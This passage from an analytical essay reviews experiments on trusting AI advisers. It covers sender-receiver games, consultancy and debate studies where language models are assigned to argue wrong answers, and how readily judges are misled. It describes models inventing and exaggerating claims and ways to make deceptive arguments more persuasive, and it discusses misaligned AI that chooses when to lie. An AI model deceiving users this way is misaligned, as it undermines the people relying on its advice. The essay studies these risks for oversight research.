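Calvano and colleagues prove that the program can't settle on any of the equilibria when its ideal bid is higher than the buyer's, provided the bias isn't tiny. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the program's language kept changing. It used one or a few messages for the most valuable paintings. Below them, nearly every value had its own message at any given moment, but the program kept learning to describe each painting with the message for a more valuable one. As a message came to be used for less valuable paintings, the program switched to a higher message for the paintings it had previously described. Eventually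 the program sent the lowest message only by accident, so the buyer learned nothing from it and bid the average. The program then began using that message for paintings of middling value, and the cycle continued.

Both sides earned more from this shifting language than in the best equilibrium. But the buyer's share of the gain depends on always knowing the current code, and a buyer who relied on an old one would bid too much. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that advice would become less informative if buyers learned more slowly than the program. Most users of an AI adviser don't know that the way it gives advice has changed.

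### When the receiver can check some claims

Lies become riskier when the receiver can check some of them. In *Verification Required*, by Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), five language models played both sender and receiver in stories about job applications, insurance claims and used cars. A car seller, for example, knew 12 or 24 facts about a car. Half of these facts were checkable, but the buyer could make only two to eight checks. Each claim slightly reduced the seller's payoff, and the seller lost everything it had gained from persuasion if a reliable check exposed a lie. The buyer then estimated every fact, including the ones the seller had left out.

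Mahmud and colleagues varied how much the receiver could check, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver couldn't check anything and claims had no cost, the sender invented and exaggerated far more, and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. When the receiver automatically saw the truth of anything the sender disclosed, the sender almost stopped lying and left out unfavorable facts instead, and the receiver's estimates were most accurate. These results match the theory of verifiable disclosure, but they come from only one pair of models. The sender's silence doesn't show that unravelling failed. Claims may still have had a cost in this version, since Mahmud and colleagues mention removing it only for the version without checks, and a cost would justify some silence.

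They also conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers and vice versa. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, ranked second of five as a sender and fourth as a receiver. But GPT-4.1 mini ranked last in both roles, and the two rankings are almost unrelated across the five models.

GPT-4.1 mini was a poor receiver mainly because it spent two to four times as much on checks as the others. Its estimates were nearly as accurate as theirs. GPT-5 mini's weakness was that it rejected true claims. Weighted by importance, these made up about two-fifths of the claims it rejected, compared with about a quarter for Grok. A suspicious receiver can therefore lose a lot of good information even when it isn't often fooled.

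Grok did better as a receiver when it was given a simple rule in advance. Mahmud and colleagues told it how often the most successful receivers had checked each claim and gave it a spending limit. In the larger games, its payoff rose by about 6%, mostly because it spent less on checks.

### One expert on an unknown side

The receivers in these games knew what the sender wanted. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test closer to the buyer's problem, called *consultancy*. A judge must choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the consultant has read. The consultant is randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The judge can ask questions, and the consultant can support its claims with short quotations that the software marks as genuine.

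In the terms used earlier, α is one half and a misaligned consultant always argues for the wrong answer, so the consultant's answer alone gives judges no information. Judges can do better than their prior knowledge allows only by learning from the quotations or noticing weaknesses in the consultant's arguments.

Three later studies used the same design. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the stories and quotations, with GPT-4 Turbo as the consultant and both people and models as judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views on the subject and half skeptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and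 technical topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

All four also tested *debate*, in which a second expert argues for the other answer. The table shows how often judges were right. Where it gives two figures for accuracy without advice, the first is for the consultancy group and the second is for the debate group.

| Study | Judges | Experts | Without advice | One consultant | Debate |
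|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | people | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | people | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | models | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | people | GPT-4o | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | people | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |
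| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 84%, 85% | 77% | 79% |

People learned a lot from a single consultant in the two studies with verified quotations and nothing in the other two. The quotations probably explain much of this difference, although the studies also differ in topic and in what the judges already believed. Khan and colleagues point out that without quotations, an expert on the wrong side could make up a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell.

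The consultant's skill matters too. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so badly that judges were right more often when it did so (87%) than when it argued for the right answer (74%).

Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 drafts and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This helped mainly with arguments for wrong answers, because the models already argued well for right ones, and it made the judges less accurate. A consultant who could win every argument on either side would bring accuracy down to 50%, as the theory predicts for unverifiable advice at α = 0.5. The better results in the table therefore depend partly on consultants who weren't very good at lying, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

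### How readily people give up a correct answer

Rahman and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before and after the consultation, so their results show how far people followed the consultant. At the end, judges agreed with the consultant in about 73% of sessions, although the consultant was right in only 49%.

When the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, the judge changed it in 133 of 223 sessions. The new answer was right in 62 of those 133 sessions, or 47%, so the people who switched would have done slightly better by keeping their first answer.

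People were more likely to switch answers when the consultant was correct. Those whose first answer was wrong accepted a correct consultant's argument 75% of the time, while those whose first answer was right accepted an incorrect consultant's argument 51% of the time. But more people in these sessions had started out right than wrong, so more switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

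People with mainstream views were easier to mislead than skeptics. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, 40% of the mainstream group still gave the correct answer at the end, compared with 61% of skeptics. Skeptics may be more used to resisting advice in general, though Rahman and colleagues selected them for their views on COVID-19, not for distrust of AI.

In Kamijo and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, participants with no evidence of their own made the opposite mistake. They followed a human adviser only about 75% of the time, when they should always have done so. People therefore followed advice at about the same rate in both experiments, although the advice deserved much more weight in this one. We would expect this if people's willingness to follow advice depended only weakly on its credibility, but the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion.

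Hearing advice can also make language models less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly before hearing a consultant and 77% afterwards. A judge who weighed the arguments correctly would expect to do at least as well after hearing the consultant, since the judge could always ignore the advice.

In another version, the prompt gave the judge model either a correct or a false general belief about each topic. A consultant lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% for judges with correct beliefs and raised it from 11% to 21% for those with false ones. Accuracy moved toward 50% in both groups, as it would if the judges gave too much weight to which side the consultant was on.

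### What a second expert adds

People were more accurate with a debate than with one consultant in every comparison in the table except the one with GPT-4 as the expert. Michael and colleagues examined the mistakes judges made with human experts. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence.

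The judge of a debate also knows that exactly one expert is defending the right answer, because one expert argues for each answer. A user who consults two AIs can't count on this, because both may be misaligned.

Part of debate's advantage may come from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) isolates this effect with *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other. Any further gain from debate must then come from the replies. A buyer could imitate this by asking one AI for the best case that the painting is genuine and the best case that it is a fake, though a misaligned AI could deliberately make one case weaker.

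The evidence for debate is weaker when the judge has the same information as the debaters than when only the debaters have read the relevant text. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when both have the same information.

Carro and colleagues report a significant improvement for people, from 41% to 58%. But the debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may be a return toward 50%. The groups had only roughly 90 and 80 members, so the final nine-point gap between them could also be due to chance.

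When the prompt gave model judges no beliefs about the topic, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

Groups of judges can correct some individual errors. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. When the judges were three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outvoted judge gave in during discussion 26% of the time if it was right and 18% of the time if it was wrong. With a mix of models, these rates were reversed.

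### Assigned sides and hidden aims

A consultant argues for a wrong answer because the experimenters instruct it to. These experiments measure how well a model can mislead people when asked, but they don't measure how often a model has misaligned aims of its own. They are also an imperfect guide to how much damage a model with such aims could do.

Judges may do better in these experiments than users would with a secretly misaligned AI. Training that encourages honesty may make a model worse at arguing for a falsehood. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. The experiments also randomly assign the questions a consultant must lie about, whereas a model with hidden aims could choose when to lie.

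The share of consultants who argue for the wrong answer also matters. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study took turns as experts, so they knew that this share was half and had good reason to look for lies. Someone who thinks an AI is 99% likely to be aligned has much less reason to look for them. That person is right, on average, to follow the AI's advice more often, but a misaligned AI will also succeed in deceiving them more often.

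In another respect, the judge's task in consultancy is harder than that of a user with a real AI adviser. A consultant assigned the correct answer still argues only for that answer, whereas an aligned adviser would volunteer evidence against its own view and admit when it was only 60% sure. Judges' accuracy with one consultant therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on users' accuracy with a real adviser at the same α.

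Researchers could get closer to the real problem by training a hidden bias into some copies of a model and mixing them with unaltered copies. People would consult a copy without knowing which kind it was. Varying the share of biased copies would show whether people's trust changes with α, which an experiment with fixed even odds can't do.

### Limits on reports and on confidence

None of the experiments described here directly tests a trust region. That would require an adviser that reports probabilities, a known α, and receivers whose bids researchers could compare with the rule. Consultants argue for one side and never state a probability, so the judge has none to clip.

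The evidence on restricted reports is also indirect. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told their models how many intervals to use but let them write any message. Khan and colleagues limited how many words an expert could use but not which claims it could make, as did Carro and colleagues. None of these studies compared a free answer with a bare yes or no from the same adviser.

The judges' confidence gives some reason to think a limit would help. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus a small deduction for each extra round. Someone who always says 50% gets −1 before deductions. Judges with a human consultant were right 74% of the time, but their average was slightly below −1 even before deductions, because they were sometimes very confident in a wrong answer. A judge with the same accuracy who always said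 they were 74% sure would have averaged −0.83.

Rahman and colleagues found the same problem with a different measure, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and whether the answer was right. It was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, and someone who always said 50% would get 0.25. (The judges may not have read the scale from 0 to 100 as a probability, which would account for part of the gap.)

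However, a low limit would throw away useful information. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, people who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' debates, people with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right only 74% of the time, and those with at least 85 were right 75% of the time. It would have been reasonable in that experiment to treat any confidence above 75% as 75%, much as a buyer with a trust region treats high reports, but because people were overconfident, not because the adviser might be misaligned.
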